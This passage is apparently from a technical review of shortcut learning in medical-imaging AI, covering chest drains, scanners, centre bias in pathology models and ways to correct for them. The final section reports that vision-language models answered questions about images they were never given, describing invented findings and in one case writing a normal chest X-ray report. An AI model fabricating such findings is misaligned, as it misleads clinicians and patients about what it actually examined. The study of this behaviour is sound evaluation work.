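Later work makes the drain a more convincing explanation. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight foundation models on 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax. A drain was visible in 74% of images with pneumothorax and 11% of those without. By the formula used earlier for hospitals, a program that looked only for a drain would have an AUC of (1 + 0.74 − 0.11)/2, or about 0.81.

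In this collection, 77% of the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces had drains, compared with 71% of the largest quarter, so the untreated cases were not smaller. Li and colleagues then looked at the smallest quarter alone. When they trained only a new last layer on top of each fixed model, the best model detected 96.7% of the small pneumothoraces with a drain. They describe all the models' sensitivity to those without a drain as no better than random guessing. Training each whole model helped, but the best still detected only 72.0% of the small pneumothoraces without a drain.

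They also trained the models to outline the area of the pneumothorax, which the presence of a drain does not reveal. The best network outlined small pneumothoraces poorly, with a Dice score (the measure of overlap used for the ultrasound outlines) of 31 out of 100 for cases without drains and 25 for cases with them. The untreated cases were, if anything, slightly easier to outline, so the models are unlikely to have missed them because they were harder to see.

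"No better than random guessing" is an overstatement, because sensitivity has no fixed chance level. A detector that finds half of all cases with few false alarms has real skill. The best of the eight models had an AUC of 0.964 over pneumothoraces of all sizes. Even if it had ranked every case with a drain perfectly, it would have needed an AUC of about 0.86 on the cases without drains to reach 0.964 overall. It must also have learned something about the lung, though perhaps little that helps with small pneumothoraces.

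*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that, in an external test, CheXNet did poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when patients had no chest tube, and notably better as the share of patients with tubes rose.

### Hip fractures and the route to the scanner

A patient who has fallen and can't stand gets an urgent X-ray, probably on the emergency department's machine, while a patient whose hip has ached for a year has an X-ray at a clinic, probably on a different machine. Fractures are far more common in the first group, so the machine becomes a cue to fracture even within one hospital system, much as the hospital was a cue to pneumonia.

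Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), some of whom worked on the Mount Sinai pneumonia study, tested how much models can learn from a hip X-ray besides whether there is a fracture. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, they used 23,557 hip X-rays, about 3% of them with a fracture. They trained models to predict the fracture, five facts about the patient (sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about how the hospital handled the case, including the department, the scanner and the date.

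The models predicted all 20 variables better than chance. They distinguished the two most common scanner models with an AUC of 1.00 and the two most common manufacturers with an AUC of 0.98. They predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79, about the same as the 0.78 for fracture. A program given only the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

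None of this shows that the fracture model used these variables. To find out, Badgeley and colleagues paired each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with the non-fracture image whose recorded variables were most similar, so that those variables would no longer predict the fracture. They did this with progressively longer lists of variables.

| Variables matched between images with and without fractures | AUC for fracture |
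|---|---|
| None (chosen at random) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that it had detected fractures indirectly, through the patient and hospital variables. An evaluator who matched only on age and sex, as some earlier researchers did, would have missed this.

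### Whether matching only made the test harder

Matching removes the link between the scanner and the fracture, but it changes which unbroken hips are in the test. A randomly chosen comparison image might come from a 45-year-old with a sore hip. A matched one is more likely to come from an 80-year-old who has fallen and whose doctor wanted an urgent X-ray. That hip may have thin bone, arthritis or an old injury, so even a model that looked only at the bone would find it harder to tell from a fractured one. Doctors mark an order as urgent partly because the leg looks broken, so matching on urgency tends to select unbroken hips that doctors suspected were fractured.

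Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Under the standard bell-curve model, an AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 and an AUC of 0.52 to about 0.1. For difficulty alone to cause that drop, the matched hips without fractures would have to look almost the same to the model as the fractured ones. Yet radiologists had told these patients apart in the reports that supplied the labels, though they had several views and the patient's history to help them.

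Badgeley and colleagues also ran the matched test on the Adelaide network, whose AUC was 0.99 with and without matching. Matching therefore doesn't necessarily lower a good detector's AUC. The Adelaide test is an imperfect control, because the hospital had recorded fewer variables to match on and all its patients came from the emergency department. Running the Adelaide network on the matched Mount Sinai images would have been a better control, since any extra difficulty in those images would have affected both networks.

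Reversing the link between cue and disease can also separate the two explanations. Harder images can pull an AUC down towards 0.5, but difficulty alone should not make a model rank healthy patients above sick ones. Kina and Petersen's pneumothorax network had an AUC of 0.23 on images where only the drain or only the disease was present, so something in the healthy patients' images must have been raising their scores. A reversed hip test would compare fractures from the scanner with the fewest fractures against unbroken hips from the scanner with the most fractures. However, 207 fractures might not provide enough of these unusual cases.

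The matched test's result may not apply to hip-fracture networks in general, because the Mount Sinai model was weak. Its network had learned from everyday photographs, and the researchers never adjusted its inner layers to X-rays. They shrank each image to 299 pixels across and condensed the network's 2,048 features into the ten combinations that varied most from one X-ray to the next. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A thin crack in the bone would barely affect the combinations, so the model had little information except cues. Badgeley and colleagues say they chose this simple design because they needed to train and compare many models quickly.

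The Adelaide network, by contrast, first found the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 pixels across. It was trained on twice as many images, and fractures were about four times as common in them. Cropping to the joint would also have removed any markers at the edge of the film. Because the two networks differed in all these ways, the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

A model that predicts fractures from a patient's circumstances could still be useful by itself. But a doctor using it already knows, for example, that the patient is 80 and has had a fall, and will count those facts twice if the model's score also reflects them. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient variables as if they were independent evidence, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A single model trained on both, which could allow for the overlap, reached 0.86.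 The loss is small, but a doctor couldn't tell which patients it affected.

### Finding a cue that nobody has labelled

Subgroup and matched tests work only if somebody has thought of the cue and recorded it for each patient. Hospitals rarely record whether an X-ray shows a drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the more general point that the groups on which a model fails often don't correspond to the information developers have.

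Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically. They used a standard clustering program to group the test images with pneumothorax by the network's internal representation of each image, then looked for groups with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the group with few errors and 17% of those in the group with many. The program had no drain labels, but a person would still have had to look at the two groups and notice the drains. On X-rays of arms and hands, the same method did not separate images with metal implants from the rest. Those images made up 29% of one group and 26% of the other, even though the network performed much better on them.

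A newer approach breaks the representation itself into parts that a person or a language model can inspect. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, did this at the interpretability company Goodfire with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's representation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. RAD-DINO, the chest X-ray foundation model they studied, describes each patch of an image by a list of 768 numbers, z. The autoencoder approximates that list as

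z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₁₂₂₈₈d₁₂₂₈₈

where the d's are the patterns, or features, and only 64 of the a's can be active for any one patch. Because so few are active at a time, a feature often stands for one recognisable thing, such as a tube crossing the lung.

The researchers set up the worst case, with 576 training patients who had both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 who had neither. Nothing in those images favours the lung over the drain. They kept RAD-DINO fixed, trained only a last layer to diagnose pneumothorax, and looked for the cue as follows:

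1. Keep the 120 features that best separate the training images with pneumothorax from those without it.
2. For each feature, show a language model (Claude Opus 5.5) the five X-rays on which the feature is most active, with the active areas highlighted. Ask it to score from 0 to 10 how clearly the feature marks something other than evidence of pneumothorax.
3. Keep the features that score at least 8, and rank a separate pool of 600 X-rays by how strongly they show them.
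4. Compare the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked X-rays to find the directions in which the representation changes when these features appear.
5. Train the last layer again, with a penalty for responding to those directions.

For a single direction v, the simplest penalty gives

loss = diagnostic error + λ(w · v)²

where w holds the weights of the last layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If w · v is zero, the score stays the same however far the representation moves along v. The drain remains encoded, but the diagnosis no longer depends on it.

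The language model had no drain labels. In one version, its instructions did not mention drains, and it kept 38 features, including drains, heart-monitor leads, text printed on the film and the image border. In another, it was told that every pneumothorax patient had a drain, and it kept 24 features, 18 of which were also among the 38.

Both versions found the drain. Fel and colleagues had also calculated the drain's direction from real drain labels, and about 98% of its length lay within the set of directions each version found. Eight random directions would capture about 10% of it.

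The evidence that this improved diagnosis is weaker. Patients were divided into four groups, one for each combination of disease and drain. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% after training the last layer on balanced data, in which drains and disease were unrelated. With the directions from the language model, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. But each group had only 25 test patients, so 56.0% is 14 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 73%, and a lead over balanced training could be a difference of one or two patients. Random guessing would get about 50% of each group right, so even the repaired model was barely usable on its worst group.

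The procedure also depended on drain labels more than the second step suggests. Fel and colleagues had balanced the pool of 600 X-rays by drain and disease, so it contained 150 patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, a group missing from the training data. They also used drain labels to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions. A hospital without such labels could still use the language model to discover that drains were a problem, which may be the more useful part of the procedure, but it could not have tuned the repair in the same way.

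### Training a model off a cue

When developers know the cue and have labels for it, they can choose from many methods to reduce a model's reliance on it. Müller and Berens compared several on the chest X-ray task described earlier, in which the patient's sex matched the presence of fluid around the lung in 95% of the training images. Most split the network's representation into one part for the disease and one for the cue, and penalise statistical dependence between them, though they measure that dependence differently. The adversarial method instead uses a single representation and trains the network to stop a second network from predicting the cue, much as the developers of Mirai did with the mammography machine.

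The table shows the AUC, in percent, on test images where the link between sex and disease was reversed. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the features used to detect the disease (chance is 50%).

| Method | AUC, original training data | AUC, rebalanced data | Sex recovered, original data | Sex recovered, rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 46 | 84 | 85% | 67% |
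| Adversarial | 64 | 72 | 69% | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 49 | 85 | 76% | 54% |
| Mutual information | 85 | 84 | 52% | 50% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 49 | 77 | 82% | 60% |

Rebalancing, which just repeats examples of the rare combinations of sex and disease, produced nearly all of the improvement. The best separation methods scored one point higher than rebalancing, which is less than the three to five points by which results varied between training runs. The network trained on rebalanced data still encoded the patient's sex fairly well.

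Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with separation gives stronger results than rebalancing alone. Their results on eye scans support this better than their results on X-rays. On the eye scans, where the cue was an artificial filter, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUC on the reversed test from 90 to 98 and made it vary much less between runs. On the X-rays, training took 52 minutes with the mutual information method and two minutes with rebalancing.

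Without rebalancing, the distance-correlation penalty barely helped on the X-rays, probably because sex and disease were strongly linked in the training data. Two parts of the model that predicted them correctly could not also be independent, so the penalty would work against correct diagnosis. When the link is perfect, as in the COVID-19 collections, no method of this kind can make the two parts both accurate and independent.

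These experiments had one cue, but real images have several. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays in which both sex and age were linked to fluid around the lung. When they reversed both links, ordinary training gave 42.6% accuracy. An earlier method that separated the disease from only one of the two cues reached 51.0%, so the other cue was apparently enough to mislead the network. Separating both gave 70.4% and rebalancing gave 70.3%, but developers still have to name every cue in advance.

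A correction can also go too far. Kina and Petersen applied their rescaling by drain status to a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a medical foundation model. On images with a drain or a pneumothorax but not both, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.89. On images with both or neither, it fell from 0.90 to 0.73. If the classifier had stopped using the drain as a cue, the two AUCs should have been about equal. It may have begun to treat a drain as evidence against pneumothorax, or lungs under treatment may have partly re-expanded, making them harder to recognise as collapsed.

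Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, describe a training method that doesn't require labelling the cue throughout the training data. They first train a "teacher" network on a small set of images chosen to be free of the cue. A "student" network then learns from the full dataset, which includes the cue, and is penalised whenever its predictions differ from the teacher's. The penalty applies at layers throughout the network and at the final answer, because diffuse and localised cues affect different layers. They report that the student often did about as well as a network trained entirely on clean data.

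A network's layers are hard to interpret when its cues are unknown. Pedersen and colleagues used the NIH collection to track confidence across the layers of MedCLIP, the model they had tested on Spanish X-rays. Its confidence in pneumothorax rose only in the later layers. This would be expected if the model were responding to something local, but that could be either a drain or the collapsed lung itself, and the rise also appeared in patients who had no drain.

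Someone still has to assemble the teacher's small, clean collection. For pneumothorax, they would need to find enough X-rays of untreated patients, and to know that drains were the cue to look for.

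## Knee X-ray and tissue-slide models that encode irrelevant information

Evaluators look for chest drains and scanner makes because somebody has suspected that models use them as shortcuts. To find out how much other irrelevant information an image holds, researchers can train a network to predict something unrelated to the body part in the picture. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, reported training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer and whether they avoided refried beans.

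### Beer, beans and knees

The X-rays, more than 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that the network was ResNet18, a small standard design, and that its AUC was 0.73 for predicting whether patients drank beer and 0.63 for whether they ate beans. The researchers say these modest results were not due to chance.

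Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the predictions to cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and the markers used at each clinical site. A network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, an earlier conference paper from the same group (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), points out that patients and their outcomes differ between centres, as pneumonia rates did between Mount Sinai and the NIH. The same would apply to beer if people around one hospital drink more of it than people around another.

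By the formula used earlier for hospitals, a single cue would have to be present in, for example, 73% of beer drinkers and 27% of abstainers to reach 0.73 on its own. A single site or machine is unlikely to divide people that sharply, so the network probably combined several cues.

Some of those cues may have been in the knee itself. On average, men drink more beer than women and have larger knees, so a network that estimated sex from knee size would predict beer drinking better than chance without using any marker. A direct effect of beer on the knee is implausible, but an indirect link through the patient's sex, age or weight is quite possible.

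The researchers also tried to remove the cues, with only marginal success. According to Hill, a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another it had previously ignored. A network that scores just as well after developers cover the side markers may therefore have switched to the grain that the X-ray machine leaves in the image, rather than to the disease.

### An implausible label as a negative control

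A negative control is a test that should find nothing if a method works as hoped. Researchers who claim that a network has discovered a new sign of disease in X-rays assume that a good score on new patients means the sign is in the anatomy. Using knee X-rays to predict whether patients drink beer is a negative control for that assumption. Networks can make this prediction even though knee anatomy shouldn't reveal it, so a good score isn't enough to show that a sign is in the anatomy.

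Randomly shuffling the labels is a more common negative control, but it tests for something else, because it would have destroyed the link between beans and hospital that the real bean labels keep, along with every other pattern in the labels. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of the language people use about AI, conflates two problems by mentioning the bean result shortly after warning that networks can find patterns in random numbers. A network that has found a pattern in random numbers will fail on new patients, so an ordinary held-out test exposes it, but the bean network passed that test.

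Suppose a network predicted from the same X-rays which patients would later need a knee replacement, again with an AUC of 0.73. The beer result shows that this score could arise without any sign of future disease in the joint, but not that it did. Labels differ in how they are linked to site, machine and year, so the AUC that these cues can produce also differs. If knee replacements were equally common at every site, recognising the site would not help predict them, even if it helped predict beer consumption.

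A fairer comparison would use the same label throughout. Researchers could train a simple program to predict knee replacement from site, machine, year, age and sex alone, and see how well it does. They could also calculate the network's AUC separately among patients with the same site, machine and year. If it were still 0.73 within those groups, the beer result could not fully explain the network's performance.

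The need to explain a prediction depends on what the prediction is for. In Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double edged sword in medical research*, Schilling contrasts medicine with credit-card fraud, where nobody minds why software blocks a payment. An explanation is most needed when the supposed sign is new. A radiologist can check a report of a collapsed lung by looking for the lung's edge, but nobody can check a film for a sign that only the network has detected.

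### Race on chest X-rays

Race is the best-known trait of this kind. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and her collaborators showed that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, although radiologists cannot see it in the images. This shows that the images contain the information, but *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) points out that it does not show whether a network trained to detect disease uses it.

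Researchers call a trait decodable if a network encodes it, whether or not the network uses it. Race was decodable even from Glocker and colleagues' network with random weights. Encoding a trait is easily confused with using it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which introduces a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, cites as a known example that scanner identity predicted hip fractures "with perfect accuracy". This seems to refer to the Mount Sinai study, in which the perfect score was for recognising the scanner, not the fracture.

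### Comparing the weights of two tasks

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* tries to measure use directly. The network in its main experiment sorts ultrasound images of a fetus into four standard views: head, abdomen, thigh bone and chest. It turns each image into a list of numbers, z, and its last layer has a list of weights, w, for each view. The score for a view is w · z plus a constant, so the weights define a direction in which z must move for the score to rise. The method has three steps:

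1. Freeze the network and train a new last layer to name the scanner from z. This gives a direction for each scanner.
2. Discard directions in which z hardly varies from image to image.
3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between a view's direction and a scanner's direction, cos = (w_view · w_scanner) / (|w_view| |w_scanner|).

A cosine near 1 or −1 means that the two tasks rely on the same features, and a cosine near 0 means that they rely on different ones. The scanner was easy to decode, with an AUC of 0.91, but the cosines between views and scanners were close to 0. They stayed close to 0 even when the researchers trained a network to predict both, which raised the scanner AUC to 0.997. The researchers concluded that the network encoded the scanner without using it.

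That conclusion doesn't follow from the cosine alone. Suppose z has two features that vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and switching to another scanner raises both by 1. The best linear scanner classifier weights each feature by its shift divided by its variance, so its weights are 1 and 100. A disease classifier that uses only the first feature has weights 1 and 0. The cosine between them is 1/√(1² + 100²), or about 0.01, so the classifiers look completely independent. Yet switching the scanner raises the disease score by one standard deviation, nearly as much as surgical ink raised the scores of harmless moles.

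The scanner classifier relies mainly on the clearest trace of the scanner, but the disease classifier may use a fainter one. Comparing the disease classifier's scores for the same anatomy imaged on different scanners would reveal this.

To validate their method, the researchers deliberately created a shortcut by discarding images until about 70% of those for each view came from a single scanner. The cosines rose, most clearly in the network trained on both tasks. The network may have begun to use the scanner to recognise the view. But a scanner classifier trained on the same images would also learn to use anatomical features, because a thigh bone would suggest a particular scanner, and this would raise the cosine too. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these explanations with their measure.

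The researchers then examined a model that predicts premature birth from images of the cervix. Its weights aligned moderately with those for cervical length, an established sign of risk, and only weakly with those for the scanner. They aligned strongly with those for birth weight, but the researchers dismissed this result because birth weight could barely be decoded (AUC 0.61). A high cosine similarity between weights therefore means little unless the trait can be decoded well.

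### Changing how much a network encodes

In shortcut testing, which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2023, researchers train several networks to detect the same disease, each with a second output that predicts a trait such as age. Training rewards some networks for encoding age and penalises others for it, to different degrees. The researchers then measure how well age can be decoded from each network and how much its performance differs between older and younger patients.

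Suppose age becomes steadily easier to decode across five versions of a model. If the gap in sensitivity between old and young patients grows from 2 percentage points to 11 across those versions, the gap probably comes from the encoding of age. If the gap stays at 6 points, the cause is more likely something else, such as a disease that is harder to see in older lungs.

This method tests cause and effect more directly than a cosine does, because the researchers change the encoding and observe how the model's answers change. However, it requires many training runs, and if a disease alters the body in some of the same ways as ageing, penalizing the model for encoding age will also remove evidence of the disease.

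### How a laboratory marks its slides

Medical-imaging developers now often start from a foundation model, so any irrelevant information it encodes can reach every classifier built on it. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A laboratory preserves the tissue, cuts it, stains it with haematoxylin and eosin (which colour cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink), and scans the glass slide. Slice thickness, staining chemicals and scanners differ between laboratories, and all of them affect the image.

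A pathology foundation model learns from small, unlabelled patches of such slides. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues note in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) that this kind of training captures any differences in the images, including technical ones. Developers then use the model's representation of each patch to train a small classifier for a particular task.

Models seem to encode the scanner especially clearly. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted how one model, Phikon-v2, represents lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single group, while patches from the other two, which each used a different scanner model, formed separate groups. Automatic clustering partly sorted the patches by hospital but did not separate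 cancer from normal tissue at all.

### Computing the Robustness Index

To measure this, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced the Robustness Index in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar representations. They then counted, across all patches, how many of these neighbours shared the patch's biological class and how many came from the same medical centre. The index is the first total divided by the second.

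Kömen and colleagues later revised the index to count only neighbours that match the patch in class or centre, but not both. The revised index is the share of these neighbours that match in class. Neighbours that match in both or neither don't indicate whether class or centre made the representations similar.

Take a tumour patch from hospital A and its ten nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour | Number | Same class | Same centre |
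|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Tumour, hospital B | 2 | Yes | No |
| Normal, hospital A | 4 | No | Yes |
| Normal, hospital B | 1 | No | No |

Five neighbours share the class and seven share the centre, so the original index is 5/7, or 0.71. The revised index is 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33. Both values are below the dividing line, which is 1 for the original index and 0.5 for the revised one, so the centre matters more than the disease here. For the same set of neighbours, the two versions always fall on the same side of the line.

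The original and revised indices can differ greatly. If the patch had 40 more neighbours that were tumours from hospital A, the original index would rise to 45/47, or 0.96, while the revised one would stay at 0.33. The original index can therefore be near 1 even when the centre has a strong effect.

### Ten models and then twenty

De Jong and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five organs and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of the older model it was meant to improve on. A simple classifier could predict the centre from Phikon-v2's representation with 99.3% accuracy, and the organ with 83%.

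The index has to be read together with accuracy, because a poor model can also score high. In this dataset, two patches drawn at random have a 21% chance of sharing an organ and the same chance of sharing a centre, so a representation that contained no information would score about 1, which would have put it second of the ten.

The mistakes are better evidence that the centre interferes with classification. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. If the centre had no influence, 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

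They also noticed that models which recognised the organ well tended to recognise the centre well, and wondered whether recognising the organ depended on recognising the centre. It could hardly have done so in this test, because a program given only the centre would identify the right organ 25% of the time, no better than always answering "breast".

Kömen and colleagues extended the work to 20 models in PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that PathoROB scores on the revised index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute whose researchers helped build PathoROB, reported in a 2026 announcement that the hospital could be named with 88% to 98% accuracy.

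The scores behind these averages differ greatly between kinds of tissue. The table shows some of Filiot and colleagues' scores on PathoROB's three sets of images, and the lymph-node score after they retrained the models to be more robust.

| Model | Several cancers | Oesophagus | Lymph nodes | Lymph nodes, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| UNI2-h | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
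| Prov-GigaPath | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Phikon | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The low lymph-node scores are based on fewer patches than they seem to be. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that for each patch in the lymph-node data, the index used only the 11 nearest of some 20,400 patches. Most of those 11 shared both class and centre with the original patch, so they didn't count. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the score, and the contributing patches differed between models.

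Grisi and colleagues therefore proposed a margin that every patch receives. It compares the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres, d_same, with the average distance to the five nearest of another class from the same centre, d_other:

margin = (d_other − d_same) / (d_other + d_same)

If d_other is 0.2 and d_same is 0.3, the margin is −0.2, and the centre dominates. On lymph nodes, 13 of 20 models had a positive margin for the typical patch. But every model had a negative margin for some patches, from 9% of patches for the best model to 99% for the worst.

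The new margin and the index rank the models similarly, and both rankings depend almost entirely on how accurately the centre can be decoded (a rank correlation of about −0.95). A model can therefore score well by encoding less about the centre, without encoding more about disease. For example, DINOv2, a network trained on everyday photographs, was the worst at recognising tumours, at 92%, but its index of 0.56 on lymph nodes was higher than those of 12 of the 20 pathology models.

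### Whether it harms diagnosis

To test whether encoding this information harms diagnosis, researchers have built training sets in which the medical centre predicts the disease to a controlled degree, then tested the resulting classifiers on images where it doesn't. BIFOLD describes one such classifier that classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue for training.

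Grisi and colleagues ran this test on classifiers built on all 20 models. Classifiers built on models with a higher typical margin lost less accuracy as the link between centre and disease grew stronger, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three sets of images. How strongly a foundation model encodes the centre is therefore a good guide to how much classifiers built on it will be misled when the training data link centre and disease, even though a classifier does not necessarily use all the information that can be decoded from the model. The correlations were weaker (0.64 to 0.85) at centres absent from training, as one would expect, since classifiers also fail there for other reasons.

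In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of harm in whole-slide diagnosis, which combines the evidence from all of a slide's patches. They tested six foundation models on four tasks, each with slides from two centres. They measured the link between class and centre with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (each class comes from its own centre). With equal numbers in each class and centre, V equals p − q in the hospital formula, so at a V of 0.5 a program that recognised only the centre would have a training AUC of 0.75.

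Accuracy generally fell as V rose. Carretero and colleagues summarise each model by its average accuracy over the whole range of V. A classifier whose accuracy drops in a straight line from 90% at a V of 0 to 50% at a V of 1 would score 70, but so would one that is right 70% of the time at every V, so the average does not distinguish weak models from easily misled ones. With the better of the two common ways of combining patches, five of the six models averaged between 67 and 76 over the four tasks, and the sixth, CONCH, averaged 85.

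*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the scanner matters when nobody has linked it to the disease. The researchers trained classifiers on top of eight foundation models to predict survival in bowel cancer and tested them on 2,875 patients. Each patient had one slide prepared and scanned in Britain and another stained by a Norwegian laboratory and scanned on five different scanners. Scanning the same slice of tissue five times is a clean intervention test because only the scanner changes, much like adding calipers to a frozen ultrasound image.

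For six of the eight models, two images from the same patient led to the same prediction (good or poor outcome) 90% to 93% of the time. For the other two, the figures were about 86% and 80%. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the British and Norwegian slides are different slices of the tumour, but the five scans differ only in the scanner. The scanner's effect isn't necessarily shortcut learning, though the distinction matters little to the patient. A scanner can push predictions up or down even if it didn't predict survival in the training data, as ink might in images of moles.

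### Results that disagree

Ebbert and Della Corte found that a model that strongly encodes irrelevant information can outperform models that encode less of it. They tested seven models on grading prostate cancer and measured how well each encoded the identity of the slide. HistoEncoder, trained only on prostate tissue, encoded slide identity most strongly (90.3% accuracy) and also graded tissue from unfamiliar slides best (59.7%). Virchow2, the most robust model in de Jong and colleagues' test, encoded slide identity much less strongly (81.0%) but tied for last on unfamiliar slides (47.2%).

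This is weak evidence against the other studies. There were only nine slides, all from one hospital, and each came from a different patient, so a slide's identity includes real features of that patient's tissue. The grading scores are also very low. Based on the number of patches of each grade, a program that always chose the most common grade would be right about 46% of the time on the average slide. Most of the models barely beat that, so their ranking may not mean much.

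*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) reports more favourable results from controlled experiments on soft-tissue tumours. It describes the robustness of several foundation models to stains and scanners as encouraging, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. This benefit fits the other findings, because such slides weaken any link between stain and diagnosis. By contrast, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) reports that accuracy falls across twelve pathology models when the test images no longer resemble the training images.

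### Removing the signal

The simplest remedy is to correct the representations afterwards. ComBat, one such method, estimates how each centre shifts and stretches the numbers in a representation and reverses the change. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections reduced errors without eliminating them. Carretero and colleagues found that ComBat lowered their summary score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, method and task. It often improved results on lymph nodes but nearly always worsened them on one set of breast cancers.

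ComBat can remove differences due to disease when centre and disease are linked. If all the tumours come from one hospital and all the normal tissue from another, the average difference between the hospitals includes the difference between tumour and normal tissue, so subtracting it removes both. This probably explains some of the losses, though not why the results varied so much between tasks.

Henriksen and colleagues avoided the problem by using several scans of the same slice, since differences between those scans cannot be biological. They left the foundation models unchanged and trained the classifiers on top with two added penalties, one for representing the same spot of tissue differently on two scanners and one for making different predictions from the two scans. Agreement across scans on survival predictions rose above 95% for six of the eight models, with similar or better accuracy.

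A classifier that gave every patient the same score would have perfect agreement, so accuracy matters as much as agreement. Henriksen and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they made the penalties too strong. At the strength they chose, accuracy improved clearly on a second task, predicting whether an early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73 and agreement rose from 83% to 97%.

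Filiot and colleagues, who work mainly at the pathology company Waiv, instead retrained the foundation models. The average Robustness Index of ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87. In Phikon-v2's representations, images from the five Dutch hospitals became intermixed, while cancer and normal tissue separated. None of those hospitals had supplied images for the retraining, so the models had not simply learned to ignore differences among those five. The original Phikon improved much less on lymph nodes, reaching only 0.24.

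The researchers report no loss of general performance and an average improvement of 43%. That figure is the average fall in a model's combined rank among the 20 versions tested, and the underlying scores changed much less. The average across 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. These gains are small, but retraining could have lowered the scores. Because the index describes a model's representation rather than a diagnosis, a useful next step would be to build classifiers on the retrained models using data in which centre and disease are deliberately linked, as Carretero and colleagues did, and see how much accuracy they keep.

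## Vision-language models that answer X-ray questions without the X-ray

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can pick up cues from the question as well as the image. Suppose 80 of a test's 100 yes-or-no questions ask about a finding that is present, because their writers started from abnormalities in radiologists' reports. A model that always answers "yes" would score 80% without using the X-rays. Multiple-choice questions can contain more cues, for example if only one option is a plausible diagnosis. A model may also have been trained on a public test's questions and answers.

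### Removing the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) measured how much of a model's score remains when the images are removed. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six widely used question sets, three of them medical. They asked each question with its image and again without it, and did not tell the models that the image was missing.

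The models often described an image they had not been given and reasoned from that description. The researchers call this a mirage. In a separate test with 200 questions about missing images, leading models did this more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report concluding that the chest was normal.

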